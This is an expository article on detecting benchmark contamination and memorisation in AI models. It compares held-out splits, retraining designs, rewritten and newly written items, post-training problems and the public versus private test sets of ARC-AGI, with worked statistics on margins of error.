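Rotating and mirroring a Sokoban level gives eight versions of the same puzzle, and a solution to one can be rotated or mirrored to solve the others. If the seen part contains a rotated copy of a held-out level, the agent may partly remember its solution, especially if the training code rotates levels to create extra data. This raises the held-out score and hides some of the memorisation. If a tenth of the held-out levels had such copies and benefited fully from them, a true memorisation effect of 20 points would look like 18.

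To find the copies, a developer can generate all eight versions of each level as text and use the alphabetically first one as the level's standard form. Any two levels with the same standard form are copies. Before training, the developer should delete the held-out copy or put both copies in the same part.

Both parts must also have passed the same filter. Suppose that the seen questions are filtered and the held-out ones are not, and that an invented model memorises nothing. Training raises its score from 40% to 60% on the filtered questions and from 95% to 97% on the unfiltered ones. The plain gap is −37 points, which could conceal a great deal of memorisation in another model. The before-and-after formula errs in the opposite direction:

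(60 − 97) − (40 − 95) = +18 points.

The model had little room to improve on the unfiltered questions, which produced a result that looks like memorisation. The formula can remove a fixed difference in difficulty, but it is inaccurate when difficulty also affects how much a model can gain from training.

### Retraining with examples left out

When a model is trained on half of a benchmark, each example is either seen or held out, so developers have to compare scores on different examples. Training a second model on the other half gives every example both a seen score and a held-out score. Singh (2026) used this design in *LeakScale* to measure how much exposure to a benchmark raises scores on it.

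Singh created 2,048 small tasks, half of them in the database language SQL and half in Python. Each task has a unique key and four possible values, and only a private list shows which value goes with which key. A model that has not trained on the list can only guess, so it should score 25%. For each model and language, Singh trained two adapters, small sets of additional weights, on opposite halves of the list, with each entry appearing 64 times. Every task was then scored with one adapter that had trained on its entry and one that had not, so differences in difficulty between tasks could not affect the comparison. Any overall difference between the adapters also cancelled out, because each had trained on the entries for half of the tasks.

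Without the entry, the models scored about 25%, as expected. Training on it added between 3.2 and 10.7 points, depending on the model and language. These gains are small for 64 exposures, partly because the models ran with the adapters scaled down to between 28% and 44% of full strength. Singh also cautions that the experiment does not measure the effect of benchmark questions included by chance in web training data, and that each adapter came from a single training run.

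The same design would suit the hard Boxoban levels. A developer who trained two agents, each on a different half of the 3,332 levels, would need a second training run but would have a margin of error of at most about 2.4 points, compared with 3.5 for the single split.

A less demanding test compares a model trained on the whole benchmark with one trained without it. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports this comparison for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on six benchmarks. The model averaged 42.5% after training on 15,000 unrelated examples, and 53.3% after training on 10,000 unrelated examples plus three copies of all six benchmarks. The second figure is a training score, and about 11 of its points come from exposure to the benchmarks. Another copy of the model, trained on 1.2 million unrelated examples, averaged 61.2% without having seen the benchmarks.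 This held-out score is higher than the training score, so memorisation does not always produce the top result.

Leave-out experiments still need comparable groups of questions. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers inserted groups of benchmark questions into a model's training data, repeating some groups more often than others. The effect on the model's scores grew with the number of repetitions and faded as the model trained on other text. After much more training, the effect was still significant for the most repeated group, which had appeared 144 times, and for the least repeated group, but not for those in between. The researchers suspect that the least repeated questions differed from the others. Testing a model trained on none of the groups would show whether they are right.

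As with Feldman's formula, the cost of retraining usually rules this design out for large models.

### Unfiltered samples and other adversaries

A benchmark builder can measure how well a model does on the source pool by setting aside a random sample before filtering. If nobody trains on the sample, neither memorisation nor the filter can distort the score, but the score does not show how much the model memorised. Scoring the sample before and after training also shows whether training on hard questions has made the model worse at easy ones, as happened in some of Kordi and colleagues' experiments.

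One held-out sample can provide both a filtered and an unfiltered test if the builder runs the filter on it and records the results, but keeps every question. At the earlier keep rate of 13.85%, about 139 of 1,000 sampled questions would pass the filter. They would form a small filtered test, with a margin of error of about 8 points for a score near 50%.

A second filtered set, made with a different adversary, can show whether a model has learned the task or only how to handle the first adversary's weaknesses. HellaSwag was such a set for BERT models trained on SWAG, and they did badly on it. But HellaSwag differed from SWAG in several ways, including the source of many questions and the program that wrote the wrong endings. An older model, ESIM+ELMo, was not used to filter HellaSwag and trained on the matching data each time, but it still fell from 59% on SWAG to 33.3% on HellaSwag, so the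 new questions were harder in general.

A cleaner experiment would split one pool of questions at random and filter each part with a different adversary. The developer would train a model on questions that passed the first filter and test it, before and after training, on held-out questions that passed either filter. If the model improved only on questions from the first filter, that would suggest it had learned something specific to that filter. The second adversary should be unrelated to the model being trained, since Phang and colleagues found that models do unusually badly on questions filtered by related models.

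### Held-out categories in HellaSwag

HellaSwag's questions come with category labels, such as the activity shown in a video. Zellers and colleagues kept some categories out of the training set altogether, and built a test set with 5,000 questions from familiar categories and 5,000 from new ones:

| | Familiar categories | New categories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 49.7% | 45.0% | 4.7 points |
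| OpenAI GPT | 44.0% | 39.3% | 4.7 points |
| fastText, a simple word-based model | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points |
| People | 95.6% | 95.7% | −0.1 points |

Chance can account for about 2 points of each model's difference. People did equally well on both kinds of question, so the new categories are probably not harder in themselves, though they could be harder for models. Scores from before the models were trained on HellaSwag would help settle this.

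The 4.7 points show how much of BERT's performance depended on training on similar subjects. They do not measure memorisation of individual questions, because BERT had not trained on any question in either column. A random split cannot detect this dependence, since it puts every subject in both parts. Holding out categories also deals with the clusters of related questions that complicate Feldman's formula.

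With current models, holding out categories mainly tests the final stage of training. Part of HellaSwag comes from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles, and a model pretrained on the web has probably read articles from every category.

### Rewritten items

A researcher who cannot control the training data can alter the questions instead. A model that has memorised a question should do worse when the question's wording or numbers change.

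Held-out tests exposed memorisation in a controlled experiment reported in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers pretrained small language models (34 to 344 million parameters) on web text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000-problem MATH test set. With up to 10 copies, the models could solve hardly any of the problems. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to nearly the maximum. The researchers then reworded the problems without changing the numbers, or changed the numbers without changing the wording. On both versions, models trained with up to 316 copies scored 0.04% or less, the same as models that had never seen the test set.

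When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned heavily contaminated models on MATH's ordinary training problems, the models' error in predicting the original test solutions rose, but their error on the problems with new numbers fell in 14 of 17 conditions. Judged by the original test alone, the fine-tuning would have seemed harmful. The team concludes that the models were getting better at new problems while forgetting the solutions they had memorised.

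Singh found that rewriting can also fail to reveal memorisation. The study repeated its comparison with paraphrased tasks, and with tasks in which the tables, columns or data fields had new names. These are the gains from training on the private list, in percentage points:

| | Original task | Paraphrased | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
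| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Average | 6.3 | 6.3 | 4.1 |

The whole gain came from memorised entries, and renaming removed only about a third of it on average. The trained models' scores barely dropped on the paraphrased tasks, so a researcher who tested only those models might have concluded that they had memorised nothing.

The two experiments differ in what the rewriting left in place. Singh's rewritten tasks kept the unique key and the correct answer, so a model could still look up what it had learned. The MATH models had to reproduce a whole solution, and apparently needed the exact wording to do so. In the version with new numbers, the memorised answer was also wrong. A rewritten test is therefore more convincing if it changes the correct answer as well as the wording.

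A drop on rewritten questions does not prove memorisation either, because the new version may be harder. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. One version used new wording, and another replaced names with descriptions. According to the study, a model that relies purely on reasoning should show no drop. But a model has to work out whom or what each description refers to, so it might do worse even if it had never seen the original question.

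A recent test of coding agents also lacks scores from before the benchmark's release. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as 113 programming tasks written from scratch, whose solutions were never added to the public projects involved. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks and updates the automatic tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that scores fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and from 83.8% to 68.0% for Kimi-K3.1-Pro. The developers may have tuned these models for tasks like DeepSWE's, or the changes may have made the tasks harder. Testing an agent that predates DeepSWE would help separate these explanations. The size of each drop is also uncertain. The margin of error would be about 13 points if each task were attempted once and the two versions were treated as independent, although repeated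 attempts and the pairing of tasks should make it smaller.

A model's answers can reveal more than its score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also looked for hidden grading rules in what models wrote while working on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated at least one rule that it had not been given on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. One task was to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, though the instructions mention none. A model that knows choral music might guess such ranges. Guessing less easily explains a result from an earlier study that the paper cites, in which Kimi K3.1 kept applying a hidden rule after researchers had edited the task to contradict it.

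A model's steady score on altered questions does not prove that it understands them, because it may still recognise the originals, as *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) points out. The study therefore also tested eight language models on new questions in the style of MultiNLI, and all eight relied on the same shortcuts. The models had never seen these questions, so memorising them cannot have been the cause.

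### Newly written matched items

Writing new questions avoids the problem of recognition, provided they match the old ones. The best-known example from before current models is GSM1k, a new version of GSM8K introduced in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 2,108 problems without help from language models. A second person solved each one, and the team discarded those where the answers disagreed. After a quality check, the team also dropped some problems so that the answers would be similar in size to GSM8K's, which left 1,205 problems.

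The team checked in three ways that the new problems matched those in GSM8K. People who looked for the new problem among four old ones found it 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data was older than GSM8K, scored about the same on both sets. The last check is the weakest, because models that fail nearly every problem will score about the same on sets of quite different difficulty.

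Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to drop more, which suggests that memorisation was one cause. Models whose scores dropped could still solve new problems, though. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of them. Zhang and colleagues think that the strongest models may well have seen GSM8K too, but could solve such problems anyway.

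Unlike GSM8K, TruthfulQA is partly filtered. It tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Its creators wrote a large number of questions, discarded those that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly, and kept the rest as the "adversarial" part. They then used these questions as inspiration for an unfiltered "non-adversarial" part.

Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, wrote new questions to match the non-adversarial part of one category, Misconceptions. They could not do the same for the filtered part because the GPT-3 version used as the adversary was no longer available, and without it there is no way to tell which new questions would have survived the filter. Builders of filtered benchmarks can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of the adversary, or by filtering extra questions at the start and storing them.

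The team accepted its new questions only after they had passed four tests of similarity to the old ones:

- Three models from before TruthfulQA's release scored about the same on both sets. The differences were 1.2 to 3.3 points, with margins of 2.8 to 8.0 points.
- A BERT classifier trained to tell old from new was right 53.7% of the time, not significantly better than chance.
- People who saw two old questions and one new one picked out the new one 31.3% of the time, when guessing would give 33.3%.
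- A numerical measure of meaning found the new questions about as similar to one another as the old ones are.

Haimes and colleagues then tested 20 newer models on both sets. Some scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. They conclude that developers' use of the public benchmark, whether directly in training or indirectly, had inflated the scores.

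The size of the inflation is less certain than its existence, because the new questions could be noticeably harder than the originals. Passing a similarity test means only that the test found no clear difference, and the margins were up to 8 points. The team compared its results for these three models with an earlier study's test of whether models could fill in a hidden TruthfulQA answer word for word. Mistral 7B did this most often and had the least inflation. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the comparison does not support the idea that word-for-word recall explains the inflation.

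Haimes and colleagues' standard was still stricter than GSM1k's. When they applied the same tests to 50 published GSM1k problems, a classifier could distinguish these from GSM8K problems slightly but significantly better than chance. Some of the drops on GSM1k could therefore reflect small differences between the two sets. The TruthfulQA result covers only unfiltered questions, so it does not show how much of the filtered questions models had memorised.

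### Problems dated after training

A model cannot have trained on a problem written after its training ended. Some benchmarks therefore keep adding recent material. Singh mentions LiveBench, which uses recently published sources, and LiveCodeBench, which continually collects new programming problems. Collecting recent material is much less work than writing matched questions, since other people write the problems anyway.

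Testing a model on problems published after its training data ends rules out direct memorisation only if the problems are really new, and competitions sometimes reuse old ideas. Later models may also have trained on the same problems. Some of the new TruthfulQA questions appeared online in January 2024, so the set is guaranteed to be unseen only for models whose training data ends before then. Recent problems are often few, which makes scores imprecise. A single run scoring near 50% on a 30-problem competition has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

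Comparing scores on old and new problems can mislead because the difficulty of the problems can change from year to year. If a model scores 70% on last year's problems and 60% on this year's, the new ones may be harder. The size of this effect can be estimated with an older model whose training ended before either set appeared. If the older model scores 40% and 34%, difficulty accounts for about 6 of the newer model's 10-point drop and memorisation for at most about 4, assuming that the added difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points. For an adversarially filtered benchmark, the new problems would also have to pass the original filter, which requires the original adversary.

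### Matching the design to the error

| Design | Error it can detect | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of the filtered set | Memorisation during the training under study | Earlier contamination of both parts; hidden copies |
| Before-and-after scores on a split | The same, when one part is harder | Parts with different room to improve |
| Retraining with examples left out | Memorisation, with difficulty held constant | Variation between training runs |
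| Unfiltered sample of the source pool | A filtered score that misstates ability on the source pool | Says nothing about how much the model memorised |
| New set with a different adversary | Learning specific to the first filter | Other differences between the two sets |
| Held-out categories | Dependence on familiar subjects | Categories that are harder for models |
| Rewritten items | Dependence on the original wording or answer | Recognition of the original; harder new versions |
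| Newly written matched items | Inflated scores on public questions | An imperfect match in difficulty |
| Problems dated after training | Inflated scores on older problems | Changes in difficulty; reused problems |

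## Comparisons of public and private test sets

Questions written years after a benchmark, like those in GSM1k, are hard to match to the originals. A benchmark builder can reduce this problem by writing all the questions at the start, publishing some and keeping the rest secret. If a model does much better on the published questions, one possible reason is that its developers used them. ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks, works this way, and its organisers have tested several systems on the hidden puzzles.

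### The ARC-AGI task and its four sets

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI in 2019 to test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. Each task usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by making every object fall to the bottom. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right within two attempts. The tasks require no language and only basic knowledge, such as counting and symmetry. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation now runs the benchmark and holds yearly contests on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions.

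The second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in 2025. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2*, the benchmark's web page, lists four sets:

| Set | Tasks | Who has access | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 1,000 | Anyone | Training |
| Public evaluation | 120 | Anyone | Developers' own tests |
| Semi-private evaluation | 120 | The organisers, and possibly companies whose models they test online | Live leaderboards |
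| Private evaluation | 120 | The organisers only | Final contest ranking |

The names can confuse, because the "public leaderboard" on Kaggle shows scores on the semi-private tasks.

The separate private set responds to a weakness in the first version of the benchmark. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that four contests between 2020 and 2024 reused the same 100 private tasks and disclosed an estimated 10,000 scores on them. A team that changes its program and sees its score rise learns a little about the hidden tasks. After enough attempts, it can tune the program to them without seeing any. Werpachowski and colleagues found no sign of this for two classifiers on ImageNet, but ImageNet's test set is hundreds of times larger, so each score reveals much less about any one image. In the ARC-AGI-2 contests, teams see only their semi-private scores until the contest closes.

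### A training set that is easier than the test

The best program in the 2020 contest solved 20% of the private tasks, but all the teams' programs together solved 49%. Most of the successful programs used brute-force search, trying huge numbers of possible rules until one fitted. For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers removed from the evaluation sets every task that a team had solved in 2020. This is adversarial filtering with all the contestants' programs together as the adversary, and it kept at most 51% of the old private tasks. The filtering could not affect newly written tasks, which the organisers designed to resist brute-force search, often by combining several rules.

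As a second filter, the organisers kept a task only if at least two human testers had solved at least part of it within two attempts. This should remove most tasks with wrong answer keys, since two people are unlikely to make the same mistake as the key. It can also let through tasks that are too hard. If ten people try a task that only one person in ten can solve, the chance that two or more succeed is 26%. Regression to the mean therefore applies to the human results too, so a new group of people would probably do slightly worse on the chosen tasks.

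In ARC-AGI-2, the public training set contains the tasks that most testers solved easily, along with tasks from ARC-AGI-1. The web page lists 1,000 training tasks, but *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), a report on that year's contest, lists 400, all from ARC-AGI-1. The training tasks are therefore easier than the evaluation tasks, the reverse of what happens when the training set is filtered. Memorisation and easier tasks both raise the training score, so the two errors add up instead of partly cancelling. For example, a system that solves 90% of the training tasks and 50% of the evaluation tasks might not have memorised anything.

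The ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks were far harder than those of ARC-AGI-1 for the systems of the time. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 at its medium setting scored 53.0% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 3.0% on those of ARC-AGI-2. The score of the program that won the 2024 contest fell from 56.0% to 2.5%. None of these is a training score, so the drops mainly reflect harder tasks.

### Matching the evaluation sets with human testers

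ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks were easier than its private ones, which made the two scores hard to compare. For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers invited 407 people to test candidate tasks. The testers made 13,405 attempts at individual test grids and succeeded in 62% of them. Chollet and colleagues calculated the share of testers who solved each task completely, then divided the tasks so that average human accuracy differed by no more than 1 percentage point between the public, semi-private and private evaluation sets. ARC Prize expects a system's scores on the three sets to be within 1 percentage point of each other if it has not overfitted.

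That expectation assumes that tasks equally hard for people are equally hard for machines. The Sokoban and Sudoku results give reason to doubt this, since neural networks struggled with different puzzles than search programs did. The organisers also preferred to put new tasks in the hidden sets and left already public tasks in the public set, rather than assigning tasks at random. If the new tasks were harder for machines, a system that had memorised nothing would still score lower on the hidden sets.

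The organisers used AI systems as well as people in the calibration. But the leading models of the time scored below 5%, or fewer than six of 120 tasks, so their results could hardly have revealed a moderate difference in difficulty.

### The same systems on different sets

A score near 50% on 120 tasks has a margin of error of about 9 points, and the difference between two such scores has a margin of nearly 13 points. Chance could therefore hide considerable overfitting, or create the appearance of it. Confirming that two sets match to within 1 point would take roughly 19,000 tasks in each, if both were random samples.

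These are some of the available comparisons:

| System | Benchmark | Public evaluation | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | ARC-AGI-1 | 41% | 32% | |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | ARC-AGI-2 | 5% | 2% | |
| Poetiq's systems | ARC-AGI-2 | over 60% | 54% | |
| The ARChitects (2024 contest) | ARC-AGI-1 | | 56.0% | 53.5% |
| Icecuber (2020 contest) | ARC-AGI-1 | | 17.0% | 20% |

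The developers of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), the small network that scored 55% on Sudoku-Extreme, reported 41% on the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. The benchmark's organisers, ARC Prize, measured 32% on 100 semi-private tasks. Their analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, describes the 9-point drop as on the high side of normal variation and argues that a badly overfitted model could have fallen to 10% or less. The drop is weak evidence of overfitting, because the margin of error for the difference is about 10 points and the public tasks were easier.

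The ARC-AGI-2 scores are too low to compare, because the reported 5% corresponds to only six solved tasks and the 2% to two or three. jyesawtellrickson reran the evaluation in *The Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, and the model solved no tasks.

Poetiq is a company that has existing language models write a program for each task, run it and correct the errors. *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that Poetiq scored above 60% on the public set, using models that included Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1. The organisers verified 54% on the semi-private set for a version built on Gemini 3 Pro. The gap is well within the margin of error, and the two versions may have differed. Poetiq later scored 75% on the public set, but with a newer model, GPT-5.2, so that score cannot be compared with the 54%.

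According to The Decoder, Poetiq found that many language models do significantly worse on semi-private tasks than on public ones. Poetiq expected its own systems to show such a drop on ARC-AGI-1, and thought ARC-AGI-2 might be less affected because its public and semi-private sets match more closely. Contamination could explain part of the drop on ARC-AGI-1, but so could the fact that its public tasks are easier.

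The last two rows of the table give a rough check on whether the 10,000 disclosed scores helped programs fit the private tasks. The semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 date from 2024, so the earlier contests gave no feedback on them. A program tuned to the private tasks should do worse on the semi-private ones. The 2024 winner did 2.5 points better on the semi-private tasks and the 2020 winner did 3 points worse, with margins of error of about 14 and 11 points. These results show no large effect of the leaked feedback, but a 5-point effect could easily go undetected.

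### What drove the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's score

HRM's developers attributed its success to a brain-inspired architecture in which a slow planning module directs a fast working one. ARC Prize tested which of the system's features mattered and found that replacing this architecture with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score on the public evaluation tasks by only about 5 points.

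Repeated refinement mattered much more. HRM predicts an answer, feeds it back into itself and improves it. Allowing one refinement instead of none raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of this benefit came from refinement during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both were tested with only one pass. Training on altered copies of each task, with the grids rotated or the colours swapped, also helped a great deal, though 300 copies worked nearly as well as the 1,000 the developers used.

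HRM's training data matters most for interpreting its 41% score. The model trained on the example pairs of 960 tasks, including the 400 evaluation tasks on which it was later scored. This was legitimate, because it did not see the answers to the test grids and the rules of ARC-AGI give every solver the example pairs. When the organisers trained it only on the evaluation tasks' examples, leaving out the other 560 tasks, it still scored 31%, about three quarters of its original score. The organisers guess that training a separate model for each task would give around 21%.

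ARC Prize describes this as memorising solutions to the specific tasks in the evaluation, using "memorising" more loosely than Feldman's definition does. HRM had never trained on the grids that determined its score, so it had to apply each rule to a new grid. But it could do this only for tasks whose examples were in its training data. Its input is a grid and an identification number for the task, without the example pairs, and the number gives HRM no information about the rule unless it has trained on that task. Its 41% is therefore a held-out score for new grids that follow familiar rules, and does not measure how well a trained HRM would handle an unfamiliar rule.

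Direct exposure to the public examples cannot explain HRM's 9-point drop on the semi-private set. To test HRM on that set, the organisers had to train it on those tasks' examples as well, so it was trained in the same way on both sets. The drop could still be due to chance, easier public tasks, or design choices that the developers made while watching their public score.

### Overfitting through knowledge of the format

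In their contest report, Chollet and colleagues argue that language models now overfit to ARC-AGI in a way that secret test sets cannot prevent. A model trained on a large amount of public ARC material can learn what ARC tasks are usually like. If the private tasks are very similar to the public ones, the model then does better on them without having seen any. They think this is happening with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, though they cannot tell whether developers intended it.

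The evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The organisers give models each grid as numbers, without mentioning ARC or its colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. It could have learned this colour scheme from very little besides ARC data.

The example is good evidence that the model knew the format, but not that knowing it improved the model's score. Chollet and colleagues believe that this form of overfitting helps models, but acknowledge that they cannot measure how much.

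One way to measure a model's familiarity with ARC is to give it the same hidden tasks twice, once with the usual numbers for colours and once with unfamiliar symbols. Swapping colours leaves most rules unchanged, which is why HRM can train on colour-swapped copies of tasks, so the two versions should be about equally difficult. A clear drop in score on the second version would show how much the model depends on the usual numbers. The test would not measure other knowledge of ARC, such as which kinds of rule its designers favour.

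The argument also depends on which kind of generalisation a score is meant to measure. A score on hidden tasks is a fair estimate of performance on new tasks of the same kind. The organisers complain that it overstates a broader ability to adapt to unfamiliar kinds of problems. Comparing public and private scores cannot reveal this overstatement, because knowledge of the format raises both.

### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 at the end of 2026

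The winner of the 2025 contest solved 24.03% of ARC-AGI-2's private tasks. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner solved 91.25% and that four teams passed the 85% needed for the main prize. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* had already announced that 2026 would be the last year of the ARC-AGI-2 contest.

Direct memorisation is unlikely to explain a 67-point rise, because the programs ran offline on tasks that no outsider had seen, and teams learned their private scores only at the end. Some of the rise could still come from the format knowledge that the organisers describe, since the teams had a year or more to study the public tasks. According to Faisal, one entry that did not use a large language model, a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, more than the winner of the previous contest had scored on the private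 set.

Leaderboard scores are slightly less trustworthy than final ones. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 87.22% for the best of several submissions on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. Picking the best of many results exaggerates ability even without any tuning. Suppose a team submits 20 equally good versions of its program, and luck typically moves each score by about 2 points. The best score will be about 3.7 points too high on average, and the version that earned it will tend to score that much lower on a fresh set of equal difficulty.

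ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, replaces the grids with small games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. ARC Prize told contestants that nobody can memorise the games, because a hidden set holds the ones that count. Here are some scores for leading models, the first of them from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the others from Faisal:

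| Model | Standard software | Software adapted to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

Between moves, the standard software keeps only the notes a model chooses to write. The adapted version also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long sessions. Both of GPT-6 Astra's scores come from the semi-private games, so the 37-point difference is not due to how secret the games were. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

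Differences this large can invalidate a comparison between public and hidden sets. Developers usually test on public tasks with their own software, while organisers test on hidden tasks with standard software. If GPT-6 Astra's developers had reported 99.9% on public games and the organisers had reported 62.7% on hidden ones, many people would have suspected memorisation.

### Whether private benchmarks stay useful for longer

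Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 benchmarks and expected the public ones to saturate faster than the private ones, but found no statistically meaningful difference. They conclude that builders should not rely on a hidden test set alone to keep a benchmark useful.

Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to rule out a large effect. If two of the four had been saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the true saturation rate among private benchmarks would have run from about 7% to 93%. About half of all the benchmarks were saturated, so keeping a test set private could have greatly lowered or raised the rate without the difference being detectable in this comparison.

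Saturation is also a different thing from inflated scores. The index that Akhtar and colleagues use is based on how far apart the top five models are. If $s_1$ is the best score, $s_5$ the fifth best and $\text{SE}$ the standard error of their difference, then

$$S = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\text{SE}}\right)^2\right).$$

A saturation index near 1 means that the test can barely distinguish the top models. If every developer trained on a public test and gained 10 points, the top five scores would rise together and the index would stay about the same. If only one developer did so, the scores would spread out and the benchmark would look less saturated. A private benchmark can also saturate without any leak, because models have mastered the task.

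The index also tends to rate small tests as highly saturated. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, it calculates the standard error as if a test with n questions had only √n. If the top five models score between 45% and 55% on a 120-question test, the index is 0.80, which counts as high saturation even though the models fail about half the questions. With the usual standard error, it would be 0.09. This partly explains why larger tests appeared less saturated in the study.

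Akhtar and colleagues suspect that developers gradually adapt to any test that stays the same, even one whose questions never leak. This explanation resembles the ARC Prize team's argument about format. Saturation was more common among older benchmarks, at 55% of those over five years old and 43% of those less than two years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. Improvements in models would also make older tests more likely to be saturated, even if nobody adapted to those tests.

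### Benchmarks that laboratories report

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs that companies tune their models to the benchmarks they advertise. Such tuning should make the models look more capable on those benchmarks than on ones no company mentions. Epoch AI and Google DeepMind carried out the research. Google DeepMind also funded it and is one of the companies concerned.

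Their method resembles the one that Kordi and colleagues used for single questions, but it rates the difficulty of whole benchmarks. A model with capability $C_m$ taking a benchmark of difficulty $D_b$ has an expected score of

$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $\alpha_b$ describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer fits all of these numbers together to the known results. The team counted a benchmark as "optimised for" if at least one of eight major developers had published a score on it. They then estimated every model's capability twice, once from nine such benchmarks and once from ten others, all released in 2024 or later. To put the two estimates on the same scale, they included one shared benchmark in both groups, and repeated the exercise with different shared benchmarks.

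On average, models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the benchmarks that companies report, which the team equates to two months of progress. When they repeatedly split the benchmarks into two groups at random, differences at least that large arose 10% to 37% of the time, depending on the shared benchmark. The result is therefore not significant evidence of tuning or selective reporting, but with only 19 benchmarks, it is not strong evidence against either.

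The study did not compare public tests with private ones. The nine reported benchmarks included FrontierMath, whose problems are private, LiveBench, which keeps adding new questions, and SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI found that models could recite some of the solutions. ARC-AGI was also reported, but its first version dates from 2019, too early for this test.

There is a more basic limit in the formula. Suppose that tuning makes every model perform on the reported benchmarks as if its capability were higher by an amount d. Then

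$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b((C_m+d)-D_b)\big)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-(D_b-d))\big).$$

The fit is the same whether every model has gained d or the benchmarks are easier by d. The shared benchmark does not solve this, because its scores are the same in both groups. The method can detect tuning that helps some models more than others, but not an advantage that every company gained equally.

### Why nobody can separate the causes afterwards

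In both studies, people chose which benchmarks to hide or report, and their reasons could affect the comparison. A builder may keep a test private because companies compete fiercely on it, and that competition could saturate the test quickly despite the secrecy. Companies may report the benchmarks on which their models already do well, which would look like tuning even if they had trained on none of them. The ARC organisers also had a reason to put new tasks in the hidden sets, since older tasks were already public.

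A builder could remove these causes by choosing at random which tasks to publish. Suppose a team writes 2,000 tasks, publishes a random half and later tests models on both halves with the same software. Any difference in difficulty is then due to chance, and the margin of error for the difference between two scores near 50% is about 4.4 points. Models from before the release should score about the same on both halves. If later models score 10 points higher on the published half, access to those tasks is almost certainly the cause. This test would not detect gains from knowing the format, because that knowledge would help a model equally on both halves.
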